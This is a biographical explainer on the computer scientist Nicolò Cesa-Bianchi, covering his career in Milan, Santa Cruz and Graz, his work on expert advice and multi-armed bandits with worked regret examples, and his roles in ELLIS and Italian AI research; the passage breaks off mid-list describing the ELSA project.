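# Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi: career, research and public positions on AI

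## Who is Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, and where has he studied and worked?

Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi is an Italian computer scientist and a professor at the University of Milan. He works in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data and how much data and computation they need. He is one of the founders of the modern theory of online learning. His documented career has been in Milan, apart from two early stays abroad, in California and Austria.

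### What online learning is

"Online" here means that an algorithm learns in rounds, not that it uses the internet. In each round, it makes a decision, receives some feedback, and adjusts before the next. In the more familiar kind of machine learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed collection of data before it is put to use.

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) introduces the idea with weather forecasting. Every morning, you hear several forecasters estimate the chance of rain that day as a number between 0 and 1, then give your own estimate. In the evening, everyone takes a penalty, called a loss, equal to the distance between their number and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day). If you chose 0.7, your loss is 0.3 if it rained and 0.7 if it stayed dry. You repeat this every day, learning a little more about which forecasters to trust.

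This is the problem of expert advice, in which the algorithm combines the predictions of several given sources, called experts. Experts need not be people or make accurate predictions. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) allow an expert to be a black box with private information or one of many candidates in a statistical model.

The theory scores the algorithm by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. An absolute standard would be useless, because if the weather may do anything at all, every method has some run of days on which it does no better than random guessing. If the best forecaster has lost 20 points after 100 days and you have lost 26, your regret is 6, or 0.06 a day. A good algorithm drives that daily figure towards zero over time. When the weather looks random to everyone, the forecasters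 do about as badly as you do, so regret stays small. It is harder to keep regret small when one forecaster has spotted a pattern in the weather, because you have to notice quickly that this forecaster is doing well, and follow.

Now suppose you can consult only one forecaster each morning and must adopt that forecast as your own. In the evening you find out how accurate it was, but you never hear what the other forecasters would have told you. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, an online learning problem in which the algorithm receives only the result of the action it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, and refers to a gambler choosing which of a row of machines to play next. In the Austrian magazine Telematik (2002), Cesa-Bianchi explained that if you always pick the option with the best record so far, you may fail to discover that another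 would now do much better. Some rounds must therefore be used to try other options, even though they may give worse results.

How hard this is depends on where the rewards come from. Stochastic rewards come from fixed probability distributions, so each machine has its own unchanging odds and enough coins will reveal them. Nonstochastic rewards, also called adversarial, may be any sequence at all. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, picture a rigged casino whose owner sets every payout on every machine, possibly out of malice. A machine's past then guarantees nothing about its future. Regret still makes sense as a measure, because it compares the gambler only with the one machine that paid best over the same plays. (It gets murkier if the owner watches the gambler and reacts, since someone who had stuck to one machine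 might have met different payouts.)

### Milan, Santa Cruz and Graz

Cesa-Bianchi earned both of his degrees at the University of Milan. His CV of 9 August 2023 lists a master's in computer science in 1988 and a doctorate in 1993. Alberto Bertoni supervised the doctorate. Some aggregator sites get this wrong. *Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi*, a profile on the ranking site Academic Influence, gives the impression that both degrees were from the University of California, San Diego.

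During his doctorate he visited a different California campus, the University of California, Santa Cruz, where he worked with Manfred Warmuth and David Haussler. The exact dates are undocumented, but a visit in 1991 or 1992 would fit the details in *How to use expert advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997). In a footnote, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues record that he did the research while visiting Santa Cruz, partly on a grant from Italy's National Research Council whose number begins with 91. According to the paper's publication record, the group presented a first version at a conference in San Diego in May 1993.

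He was probably already familiar with learning theory by then, since the Chess Programming Wiki's *Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi* lists a 1990 paper that he wrote alone. Santa Cruz was one of the places where research on prediction with expert advice began. In 1989 Warmuth and a student, Nick Littlestone, had published the weighted majority algorithm, an early method for problems like the weather one. It gives every expert a weight, cuts the weight of those who err, and follows the weighted majority. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi later counted Littlestone and Warmuth among the pioneers who introduced the expert-advice model. Haussler and Warmuth had also helped bring into learning theory the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how rich a family of prediction rules is.

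The visit led to years of collaboration. His coauthors on the expert advice paper were Warmuth, Haussler and David Helmbold, all of Santa Cruz, and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who were both at AT&T Bell Labs by 1995. Freund had been Warmuth's doctoral student. After the first paper, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth studied the yes-or-no version of the problem in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (1994).

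Cesa-Bianchi did his postdoc with Wolfgang Maass at Graz University of Technology in Austria. According to the university, Maass trained as a mathematician in Munich, held a chair in Chicago before moving to Graz in 1991, and led its institute of theoretical computer science from 1992 to 2017. Even in 2002, Maass wrote in Telematik, the institute had only two positions for professors and three for assistants, but its research ranged from the geometry of algorithms through machine learning to computation in networks of neurons.

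The most important person he met through Graz was Peter Auer, a mathematician with a background in probability who joined Maass's institute in April 1992. Their first joint paper dates from 1994, and Auer's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) lists six joint journal articles between 1998 and 2012. Auer spent a year at Santa Cruz from March 1995. In 1995, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published their first paper on the nonstochastic bandit, which brought together people Cesa-Bianchi knew from each of his two stays.

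The exact dates of his time in Graz are harder to establish. Auer was away on civil service from October 1993 to July 1994, so the two could not have shared an institute for part of the period right after Cesa-Bianchi's doctorate. By the summer of 1994 Cesa-Bianchi was giving Milan as his affiliation, though he may have been working elsewhere. *Theorie und Praxis des Maschinellen Lernens* (Dietterich, Maass and colleagues, 1994) lists him under Milan among the participants in a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. He spoke there on learning from noisy data (data with errors in it). The 34 participants also included Warmuth, Maass, Auer and Paul Fischer of Dortmund, who later worked with Auer and Cesa-Bianchi on the stochastic bandit. The seminar report includes a complaint that learning theorists in Europe had no regular common meetings and rarely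 collaborated across borders, though Cesa-Bianchi was already collaborating across borders about a year after his doctorate.

### Posts in Milan

Cesa-Bianchi's CV lists no post between his doctorate and 2002, but other documents fill part of the gap. In August 1994 his address was the University of Milan's computer science department, and he still gave the university as his address in June 1995. An author's note in the first issue of Telematik for 2002 describes him as an associate professor there, in what was then the Department of Information Technologies. In the same issue, Maass thanked him as one of the Graz institute's outside research partners, so his connection with Graz had lasted. His rank in the mid-1990s and the year he became associate professor remain undocumented.

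He has been a full professor of computer science since 2002. He headed the university's School of Computer Science from 2013 to 2016.

In 2022 he took on a joint appointment at the Politecnico di Milano, the city's technical university, in its department of electronics, information and bioengineering (DEIB). It is unclear whether he still holds it. His home page listed DEIB under his Milan address in January 2026, but by July 2026 it listed only the University of Milan. His biography in *Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), AI4I's announcement of a seminar he was to give in Turin that July, also omits the Politecnico.

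However, the appointment still appears in Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *Cesa-Bianchi, Nicolò*, his profile at Italy's national academy, and in ELICSIR's *Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi*, a biography from an Italian foundation that lists him among its teachers. Both are undated and may be old. No announcement that the appointment ended was found, and its absence from a home page is weak evidence that it did.

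### Teaching and the LAILA laboratory

Cesa-Bianchi has taught Statistical Methods for Machine Learning, his longest-running course, since 2009. His home page also lists an advanced course on algorithms and data structures, since 2016, and one on reinforcement learning, since 2023. Reinforcement learning is closely related to the bandit problem, but an action also changes the situation the algorithm faces next. The main textbook for his machine learning course is *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. In *Meet the Board* (2026), a short profile from ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, he recommended it as the work of "two amazing scientists I had the privilege to work with". Ben-David attended the Dagstuhl seminar in 1994.

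He leads the Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence and Learning Algorithms (LAILA), a research group in the computer science department. Its members design, analyse and test learning algorithms. They focus on online learning and bandits, and also work on reinforcement learning, active learning (where the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled) and multi-agent learning (where several algorithms learn at once). They apply this work to digital markets, bioinformatics and graph mining, the search for patterns in networks. The group's news page, also undated, lists eight papers accepted at NeurIPS and three at ICML, both large general conferences on machine learning, and three at COLT, the annual Conference on Learning Theory.

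### Students and postdocs

By August 2023 ten people had finished doctorates under him, two of them with a co-supervisor, and six more were under way. These are the finished ones, from the CV of Cesa-Bianchi:

| Years | Student | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | Alex Conconi | Margin-based Online Algorithms for Text Classification |
| 2004–2007 | Luca Zaniboni (co-supervised) | Sparse Online Learning Algorithms and Hierarchical Classification of Textual Documents |
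| 2006–2009 | Giovanni Cavallanti | On Variants of Online Linear-Threshold Algorithms for Classification |
| 2008–2011 | Fabio Vitale | Fast Learning on Graphs |
| 2011–2014 | Giovanni Zappella | Learning on Graphs |
| 2011–2014 | Rocco De Rosa (co-supervised) | Confidence-based and Nonparametric Classification |
| 2016–2019 | Tommaso Cesari | Algorithms, Learning, and Optimization |
| 2017–2020 | Nicolò Campolongo | Adaptive Online Learning |
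| 2017–2020 | Leonardo Cella | Efficiency and Realism in Stochastic Bandits |
| 2018–2021 | Andrea Paudice | Design and Analysis of Algorithms for Clustering and Multi-Task Learning |

The early theses apply online methods to sorting text, the middle ones are about graphs, and Cella's is the first with bandits in its title. The six students still working on their theses in 2023 were Roberto Colomboni, Giulia Clerici, Khaled Eldowa, Emmanuel Esposito, Lukas Zierahn and Hao Qiu.

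He had also supervised eleven postdocs, starting with Francesco Orabona in 2010. Four of them (Vitale, Zappella, Cesari and Paudice) had been his doctoral students.

Many of these people continued to publish with him. His University of Milan staff page, *Cesa Bianchi Nicolo' Antonio*, shows five recent papers, each co-written with at least one of his doctoral students or postdocs. Colomboni co-wrote two of them. One, also written with Maximilian Kasy, is a 2025 article in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, on learning by trial and error which policy does the most for social welfare. The other, also written with Cesari, is on trade between a buyer and a seller.

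Nikola Konstantinov is missing from Cesa-Bianchi's CV because Konstantinov's main adviser was Christoph Lampert at IST Austria. The ELLIS doctoral programme gives each student two advisers in different countries and includes an exchange stay. Cesa-Bianchi was Konstantinov's second adviser and hosted the stay. Konstantinov later joined INSAIT, a research institute for computer science and AI in Sofia.

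## What did he contribute to online learning?

Cesa-Bianchi did all the work described here with co-authors. Most of it is about how small an algorithm can keep its regret when the future may not resemble the past.

### Expert advice

The standard method for expert advice is the exponential weights rule. Cesa-Bianchi did not invent it. It grew out of the weighted majority algorithm and related work by Vladimir Vovk around 1990. It has three steps:

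1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, predict the weighted average of the experts' predictions.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), then go back to step 2.

η (eta) is the learning rate. Suppose it is 0.5, and every day one forecaster loses 0.2 and another loses 0.8. After one day the better forecaster holds 57% of the total weight, and after ten days 95%. With a higher η, bad forecasters lose weight sooner, but the algorithm can also give too much weight to a forecaster who had a lucky week.

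The usual proof follows the total weight of all the experts. That total can never fall below the weight of the best expert. But it shrinks whenever the algorithm does badly, because the algorithm only does badly when experts with a lot of weight do badly. With N experts, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, these two facts limit the regret to (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first term is the cost of not knowing at the start who is best, and the second is the cost of reacting to noise. They balance when η is √(8 ln N / T), which gives the standard bound:

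regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

(This needs a convex loss, such as the distance in the weather problem. For other losses, the algorithm can follow one expert at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and the bound then holds on average.)

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 107, or about 0.011 per round. The bound grows slowly as experts are added, and with 1,000 experts over the same number of rounds it is about 186.

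In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Haussler, Helmbold, Schapire and Warmuth proved a slightly different bound for yes-or-no outcomes. The regret is at most √((T/2) ln(N+1)) + ½ log₂(N+1), or about 111 in the same example. The bound has N+1 instead of N because they add an expert who always predicts the opposite of the first expert, so that the best expert never loses more than half the available points. Their algorithm also pushes the weighted average towards 0 or 1 before outputting it.

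Earlier researchers had shown that the algorithm's loss divided by the best expert's loss approaches 1. The new paper gave precise bounds on the difference between the two losses, to its authors' knowledge for the first time, and showed that the bound is close to the best possible. If the weather is a coin flip and ten experts guess by flipping coins, any algorithm will lose an average of 5,000 points over 10,000 days, and so will each expert. But the luckiest expert will typically lose about 77 fewer by chance, so no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below 77. As the numbers of experts and rounds grow, the ratio between this lower limit and the paper's bound approaches 1.

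The group also found the optimal strategy by working backwards from the last round. The computation grows exponentially with the number of experts, so the strategy is too slow to use with many of them. The simple weighting rule gives nearly the same guarantee with much less computation.

If you know in advance that the best of the ten experts will lose at most 100 points, you can choose a learning rate that keeps the regret below 17. If you know nothing, not even how long the game will last, the algorithm can start with an assumed limit on the best expert's loss and restart with a larger one whenever the limit proves too low. This makes the guarantee roughly four times worse. The group also applied its results to ordinary machine learning from a fixed set of random examples, improving some of the best known bounds by constant factors.

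### Bandits

Exponential weights cannot be used unchanged on a bandit problem, because the algorithm never learns how the actions it didn't choose would have done. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire, adapted the method to this setting. A first version of the paper had appeared in 1995. Its motivating example was a computer that repeatedly chooses a route for sending data through a network. Delays on each route may not follow any fixed distribution, so the paper makes no statistical assumptions.

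Their algorithm, Exp3, chooses an action at random, with higher chances for actions that seem to have done well. It then divides the observed loss by the probability of the chosen action, and records an estimated loss of zero for every other action. If an action has a 10% chance of being chosen and would lose 0.5 this round, the algorithm records a loss of 5 for it one time in ten and 0 the rest of the time. These average to the true loss of 0.5, so the estimate is unbiased even though any single value is far off. Exp3 then applies exponential weights to the running totals of these estimates.

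In their 2012 monograph, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that with K actions the expected regret of Exp3 is at most √(2TK ln K) if the rewards do not react to the algorithm's choices. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 679. (The larger constant in the 2002 paper gives about 1,260.) With expert advice the figure was 107, so seeing one result instead of ten makes the guarantee more than six times worse. Part of this gap comes from the method of proof, but most of it is unavoidable. Auer and colleagues showed that no bandit algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(KT), so the bound must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of actions and cannot depend on its logarithm alone.

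Game theorists studied this problem first, in the form of a player who sees only their own payoffs in an unknown repeated game. Alfredo Baños treated a version of it in 1968. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, computer scientists rediscovered the problem in the 1990s, and Auer and his co-authors made its link to stochastic bandits clear by naming it the nonstochastic bandit.

For stochastic rewards, the best-known algorithm from this group is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". After trying each machine once, the gambler always plays the machine with the highest value of

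average reward so far + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the total number of plays so far and n_j is the number of plays of that machine. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 100 plays, machine A has averaged 0.6 over 90 plays and machine B has averaged 0.5 over 10. A scores 0.92 and B scores 1.46, so the gambler plays B. The bonus shrinks as B's record grows, and if B really is worse, the gambler soon returns to A.

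Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that regret in the stochastic problem must grow at least logarithmically with the number of plays, and they found methods that achieve this rate in the long run. Rajeev Agrawal simplified these methods in 1995, and UCB1 is a variant of his rule. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved that UCB1's regret is logarithmic after any number of plays, for any rewards between 0 and 1.

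Logarithmic growth does not help much at first. In one test case from the UCB1 paper, the best of ten machines pays out 90% of the time and the others 60%. After 10,000 plays, the UCB1 guarantee is about 2,220, much weaker than the 679 for Exp3. After a million plays, it is about 3,330, while the Exp3 guarantee has grown to almost 6,800. Actual regret is often far below either figure. In simulations of up to 100,000 plays, a cruder method that usually plays the machine that has done best so far, and sometimes picks at random, did best in most cases, but it needed careful tuning for each case and UCB1 needs none.

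UCB1 suits machines with fixed odds, because it uses a machine's past average to predict its future payouts. It makes no random choices, so an opponent who knows the rule can work out which machine it will choose next and make that machine fail. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an opponent who does this to any predictable algorithm. In every round, the chosen machine fails and either machine 1 or machine 2 pays out. The gambler wins nothing, but over 10,000 rounds one of those two machines must have paid at least 5,000 times. Exp3 avoids this because its choices are random, but it learns more slowly than UCB1 when the odds are fixed.

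The contrast between the two growth rates can mislead, though, because the UCB1 bound gets worse as the best machine's lead over the others shrinks. Auer and colleagues pointed out that for any given number of rounds, even without a malicious casino owner, there are fixed odds so close together that every algorithm has regret of order √(KT).

Researchers later found algorithms that do nearly as well as possible in both worlds without the user having to specify which one applies, and some of these are simple variants of Exp3. Cesa-Bianchi wrote a 2024 paper on such algorithms with Yuko Kuroki, Alberto Rumi, Taira Tsuchiya and Fabio Vitale, according to ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers.

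### Two books

By the early 2000s, several fields had worked on prediction without statistical assumptions, often under different names. James Hannan had studied it in repeated games in 1957, and Thomas Cover in the prediction of binary sequences in 1965. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona brought this work into one framework in their book *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. It starts with expert advice, then covers limited feedback, repeated games, data compression and investment.

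If you split your money equally among ten stocks and leave it alone, each stock's share of your portfolio grows or shrinks with its performance, much as an expert's weight does. You can then compare your final wealth with that of someone who put everything into the best stock.

The 2012 monograph with Sébastien Bubeck, then at Princeton, did a similar job for bandits. It treats the stochastic and nonstochastic problems side by side, with UCB and Exp3 as the basic method for each. It then covers contextual bandits, where the algorithm gets some information before it chooses (such as details about a website visitor before it picks an advertisement), and problems with very many related actions, such as routes through a network that share links. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi left out Markovian bandits, in which playing a machine changes its state, because these need quite different mathematics.

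Bandits with expert advice, a topic in the monograph, combines both halves of Cesa-Bianchi's early work. Experts recommend actions, but the algorithm sees only the result of the action it takes. He returned to this problem in 2025 with *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*, written with colleagues. They proved that with N experts, K actions and T rounds, where N is larger than K, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(KT ln(N/K)) under a restricted form of feedback. An existing algorithm already achieved this rate, so the new result closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

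### Taxes and trade

More recently, Cesa-Bianchi has applied these methods to economic problems where the learner cannot observe the quantity it is meant to maximise. The main example is *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* (*Econometrica*, 2025), which he wrote with Colomboni and Kasy, an economist at Oxford.

In their basic model, people arrive one at a time, and a policymaker sets a tax on a purchase for each person. Someone who values the purchase at 0.7 and faces a tax of 0.4 will buy, so the government collects 0.4 and the buyer keeps a benefit of 0.3. At a tax of 0.8, the same person does not buy, and both amounts are zero. Social welfare is the revenue plus a weighted private benefit, where the weight reflects how much the policymaker cares about that benefit. The policymaker sees only whether each person bought, not how much they valued the purchase.

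Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues illustrate why the difference between welfare and visible results matters with an algorithm that sets unemployment benefits to maximise employment. It might succeed by making unemployed people as miserable as possible.

To estimate the private benefit at a tax of 0.4, the policymaker has to know how many people would still buy at 0.5, 0.6 and so on, and so must keep testing tax rates already known to be bad. Cesa-Bianchi and his coauthors use a version of the Exp3 algorithm that chooses from a grid of tax rates and does this extra testing. Over T rounds, its regret relative to the best constant tax grows like T^(2/3), and they prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from a logarithmic factor. For an ordinary bandit, regret grows like T^(1/2). Halving the regret per round therefore takes about eight times as many rounds in the tax problem, compared with four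 times as many in an ordinary bandit. Regret can also be kept to T^(1/2) in the tax problem if people's valuations come from a fixed distribution and welfare is a concave function of the tax, meaning roughly that it has a single hump. The algorithm can then repeatedly narrow the interval that contains the best tax rate.

In bilateral trade, a platform proposes a price to a new buyer and seller each round, and they trade only if both accept. Cesa-Bianchi studied this problem with Tommaso Cesari, Colomboni, Federico Fusco and Stefano Leonardi. It is harder than taxation because a price just below the seller's minimum loses the whole deal, however much the buyer wanted it. A 2023 draft of the welfare paper by Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy compares how fast regret must grow in each problem, ignoring logarithmic factors:

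| Problem | A few fixed prices or rates | Any price or rate |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist setting a price | T^(1/2) | T^(2/3) |
| Taxation | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Bilateral trade | T^(2/3) | T |

The T in the last row means that the platform's regret per round never shrinks in the worst case. The group later showed that learning becomes possible against a "smoothed" adversary, which cannot set the traders' valuations with perfect precision. Others have since studied the platform's own profit, for example in *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) and *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026).

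### When the best fixed action is a poor standard

Low regret only means doing about as well as the best single action, which may be bad. For example, if one slot machine pays out in every odd round and another in every even round, a gambler who alternates between them can win every round. Sticking to either machine wins half the time, so a gambler with no regret may also win only half the time.

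One answer is to compare the algorithm with a changing sequence of actions. Auer and colleagues did this in the original Exp3 paper by modifying the algorithm so that its regret against any sequence depends on how often the sequence switches. The guarantee is useful if the best machine changes a few times in 10,000 rounds, but worthless for the alternating machines. *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues, including Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) takes a related approach to problems where the algorithm sees more than one result. Its bounds depend on how much the losses change from round to round, and extend to comparisons with changing decisions.

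In *Learning Periodic Strategies in Blocking Bandits*, Cesa-Bianchi, Zierahn and colleagues (2026) study a problem where the learner cannot play the best machine every round, because playing a machine puts it out of use for a set number of rounds. They show that finding the best possible schedule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it, even with every reward known in advance. They therefore compare the algorithm with the best repeating schedule, which is easy to compute. With K machines, this schedule always earns at least 1/K of what the best possible one would, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in the long run.

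Their algorithm's regret against the best repeating schedule grows like T^(2/3), and they show that this is essentially the best achievable rate. Their proof of the lower bound shows that the problem is at least as hard as a bandit problem in which every change of action adds a penalty. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) slightly lowers the rate for that older problem, to (T/log T)^(2/3).

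Regret is also a poor guide when the environment reacts to the learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the classical model as "stateless", because an action affects only the current payoff. For example, two players might repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Cheating always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but both players do better when both cooperate than when both cheat. If your opponent copies your last move, you can cheat forever and have no regret, because cheating was the best reply to every move your opponent made, even though cooperating from the start would have given you a higher total payoff.

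Researchers defined policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by playing one fixed action throughout, taking into account how the environment would have reacted. Keeping policy regret low is impossible in general, since an opponent might punish the learner forever for its first move, but it becomes possible if the opponent remembers only the last few rounds.

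## What has he done for learning theory, ELLIS and Italian AI research?

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, where volunteers from the field review papers and decide which to accept. Cesa-Bianchi has helped run such conferences since 1997. From 2018 he also took on posts in ELLIS and Italian AI programmes, where decisions are more often about people and money than papers.

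### Conferences and journals

Cesa-Bianchi has served on the steering committees of three learning theory conferences, according to his CV of August 2023. These committees typically choose the next host and programme chairs and settle the conference's rules. From 1997 to 2000 he served on the committee of EuroCOLT, the European Conference on Computational Learning Theory, which gave European researchers the regular meeting that participants at the 1994 Dagstuhl seminar had complained they lacked. He served on COLT's committee from 2000 to 2003 and from 2014 to 2016. He then served until 2019 on the committee of ALT, the International Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory, which covers many of the same topics as COLT.

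Cesa-Bianchi was programme co-chair of COLT at Stanford in 2000 and of ALT in Lübeck in 2002. Programme chairs recruit reviewers, assign papers to them and make the final decision when they disagree. He also co-edited a special issue of *Theoretical Computer Science* that came out of the ALT conference and appeared in 2006.

He was a programme co-chair of NeurIPS 2018, held in Montréal that December. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2018 Venue Overview* lists 4,856 submissions and 1,009 acceptances, or about 21%. Of the accepted papers, 30 got a full talk, 167 got a short "spotlight" talk and 812 were posters. At three reviews per submission, that many papers would need more than 14,500 reviews. No chair can read more than a small fraction of the papers, so most of the work is choosing and organising the people who review them. He shared the job with several others, and the bibliography dblp, in *NeurIPS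 2018*, lists him as one of six editors of the proceedings.

He had already co-organised three workshops at the same conference, on how to choose the right complexity for a model (2011), trade-offs in machine learning (2012) and how to prioritise online content (2017).

He was president of the Association for Computational Learning from 2006 to 2009. The COLT conference has new programme chairs each year, but the association maintains it across years, so its president has to consider the whole series. His work as president is undocumented.

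He has also been an associate or action editor of at least one journal at all times since 2001. These editors find reviewers for individual submissions and use the reviews to decide or recommend what should happen to each paper. He held these roles at *Machine Learning* (2001–2011), the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (2009–2013), *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* (2011–2014) and *Information and Inference* (2012–2023). Since 2022 he has been an editor at *TheoretiCS*, which covers all of theoretical computer science.

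He has also judged researchers and institutions. Between 2009 and 2015 he sat on a panel for the European Research Council's Advanced Grants, which go to established scientists. In 2018 he chaired the panel that evaluated work on optimisation, machine learning and statistics at Inria, France's national institute for computer science. In 2020 he became chair of the scientific advisory board of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence and the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. He joined a panel evaluating ETH Zurich's computer science department in 2022.

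### His part in ELLIS

ELLIS is a network of researchers who keep their jobs at their own universities and institutes. Its stated aim is lasting international leadership for AI developed in Europe. Cesa-Bianchi was among its promoters when it launched in December 2018.

The network has several overlapping parts, and Cesa-Bianchi has a role in each of the main ones. The definitions and late-2026 figures come from ELLIS's *Resources for Journalists*.

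| Part of ELLIS | What it is | Number | His role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | Leading AI scientists with more than ten years of research experience | 560, including early-career "scholars" | Fellow since 2019 |
| Units | Local hubs for researchers at existing institutions | 49 | Co-founder and co-director of the Milan unit |
| Research programmes | Groups of researchers from across Europe who work on one subject | 16 | Co-director of one programme |
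| Board | The main governing body, made up of nine researchers | 1 | Member since 2022 |

Cesa-Bianchi co-directs the ELLIS programme Interactive Learning and Interventional Representations, according to his profile at the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei. ELLIS programmes group researchers by topic, while its units group them by workplace. Interactive learning includes bandits and other problems in which the algorithm's choices affect the data it receives. The other half of the title refers to models that can predict the effect of an intervention. For example, hospital records might show that patients on a certain drug do worse, but only because doctors give it to the sickest. A model that has only learned this pattern cannot predict the effect of giving the drug to someone else.

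*Organisation*, ELLIS's register of its offices, also lists him under the committees that select the network's fellows and scholars. Giulia Clerici, who was one of his doctoral students in 2023, coordinates these committees.

The board sets the strategy for the whole network, together with the directors of its programmes and of areas such as membership. It also makes public statements about AI. In October 2025 ELLIS (2025) announced a nine-person board that its members had elected earlier that year for a two-year term. Cesa-Bianchi was one of the five who stayed on, and his present term should end in 2027. The other four were new. Serge Belongie of the University of Copenhagen became president, succeeding Bernhard Schölkopf, a co-founder who had led ELLIS from the start.

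### The Milan unit

Four universities presented the Milan unit at the city hall on 17 November 2021, with the mayor, Giuseppe Sala. They were the University of Milan, the Politecnico di Milano, the University of Milano-Bicocca and Bocconi University, which is best known for economics. The University of Milan's *L'intelligenza artificiale che unisce* (2021), the joint press release, names one founding coordinator from each:

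- Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, professor of computer science at the University of Milan
- Nicola Gatti, then associate professor of computer engineering at the Politecnico
- Gabriella Pasi, professor of computer science at Milano-Bicocca
- Riccardo Zecchina, professor of theoretical physics at Bocconi

They agreed to take turns as director, and Cesa-Bianchi went first, for one year. It is unclear whose turn it is now, because in mid-2026 ELLIS gave the title of unit director to Cesa-Bianchi, Gatti and Pasi, and Cesa-Bianchi calls himself co-director.

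The universities argued that Europe had to compete with the United States and China in AI, and that Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan had made AI a priority. Bocconi's rector, Gianmario Verona, added that economics and AI now stimulate each other. Cesa-Bianchi's papers on taxation and trade are examples of this.

The unit began with four lines of research: interactive machine learning, neural networks, health and computational biology, and the processing of human language. Interactive machine learning was the closest to his own work. The list has since grown. ELLIS's *Milan* pairs interactive learning with game theory and connects neural networks with neuroscience and older forms of AI. It adds computational social science, and also statistical learning and non-convex optimisation. (An optimisation problem is non-convex when a search can get stuck at a solution that beats its neighbours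 but is not the best overall. Training a neural network is usually like this.)

According to the Politecnico di Milano's page *The ELLIS Unit Milan*, the unit has 7 fellows, 3 scholars and 37 members, and is the largest in Italy. These numbers may be slightly old, because the page, though still online in August 2026, lists 43 sites in the ELLIS network, which now has 52.

The unit organised a workshop with RIKEN AIP, a Japanese centre for AI research, at the University of Milan on 7 and 8 May 2026. ELLIS described it as a closed event, with a live stream for partners in ELIAS, one of the European projects in which Cesa-Bianchi takes part.

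### Advising on Italian AI research

In 2018 Cesa-Bianchi joined the steering committee of the AI laboratory of CINI, a computer science consortium of Italian universities. The laboratory is a national network of research groups. The next year he joined a group that advised Italy's ministry for universities and research on AI, cybersecurity and robotics. The group's recommendations and his contribution to it are undocumented.

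Also in 2019, he joined the steering committee for a national doctorate in AI at the National Research Council (CNR), Italy's largest public research body. In a national doctorate, universities across the country train students in a shared programme.

His largest Italian project was FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research). The CNR proposed it with the CINI laboratory, according to the Politecnico di Milano's *Research Projects*. It ran from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the research ministry gave it €114.5 million from the recovery plan, according to FBK Magazine's *AI for the future of Italy* (2025). It had 25 public and private partners and involved 350 established researchers, 150 research assistants on fixed-term contracts and 100 doctoral students.

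FAIR had a foundation in Pisa as its "hub" and ten "spokes" in different regions, each with its own subject. According to his CV, Cesa-Bianchi co-coordinated Spoke 4 from 2023. Its subject was adaptive AI, meaning systems that can adjust when their circumstances change, which is close to online learning.

The Politecnico di Milano, not the University of Milan, coordinated this spoke, with Bocconi as the affiliated university, according to the Politecnico's *Kick-off meeting of FAIR*. Cesa-Bianchi's joint appointment at the Politecnico probably explains how he came to share the role. Nicola Gatti, his fellow coordinator in the Milan ELLIS unit, was responsible on the Politecnico's side. The work of Cesa-Bianchi's own group in Spoke 4 is undocumented.

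He has also led research funded by the ministry's PRIN scheme for projects of national interest. From 2019 to 2022 he led Milan's part of a project on algorithms, games and digital markets. He then led all of its successor, "Learning in Markets and Society" (2023–2025), whose title matches his research's turn towards taxes and trade.

### European projects on safety and sustainability

Cesa-Bianchi has been the local principal investigator, responsible for his institution's share of the work and funding, in three EU projects linked to ELLIS. The first was ELISE, a network of AI research centres that ran from 2020 to 2024.

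ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, began in September 2022 with €10 million of funding. Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany coordinated it. Its planned research, set out in the University of Oxford's *ELSA*, had three parts:

- **Technical robustness and safety:** whether a system keeps working properly when something goes wrong or someone attacks it
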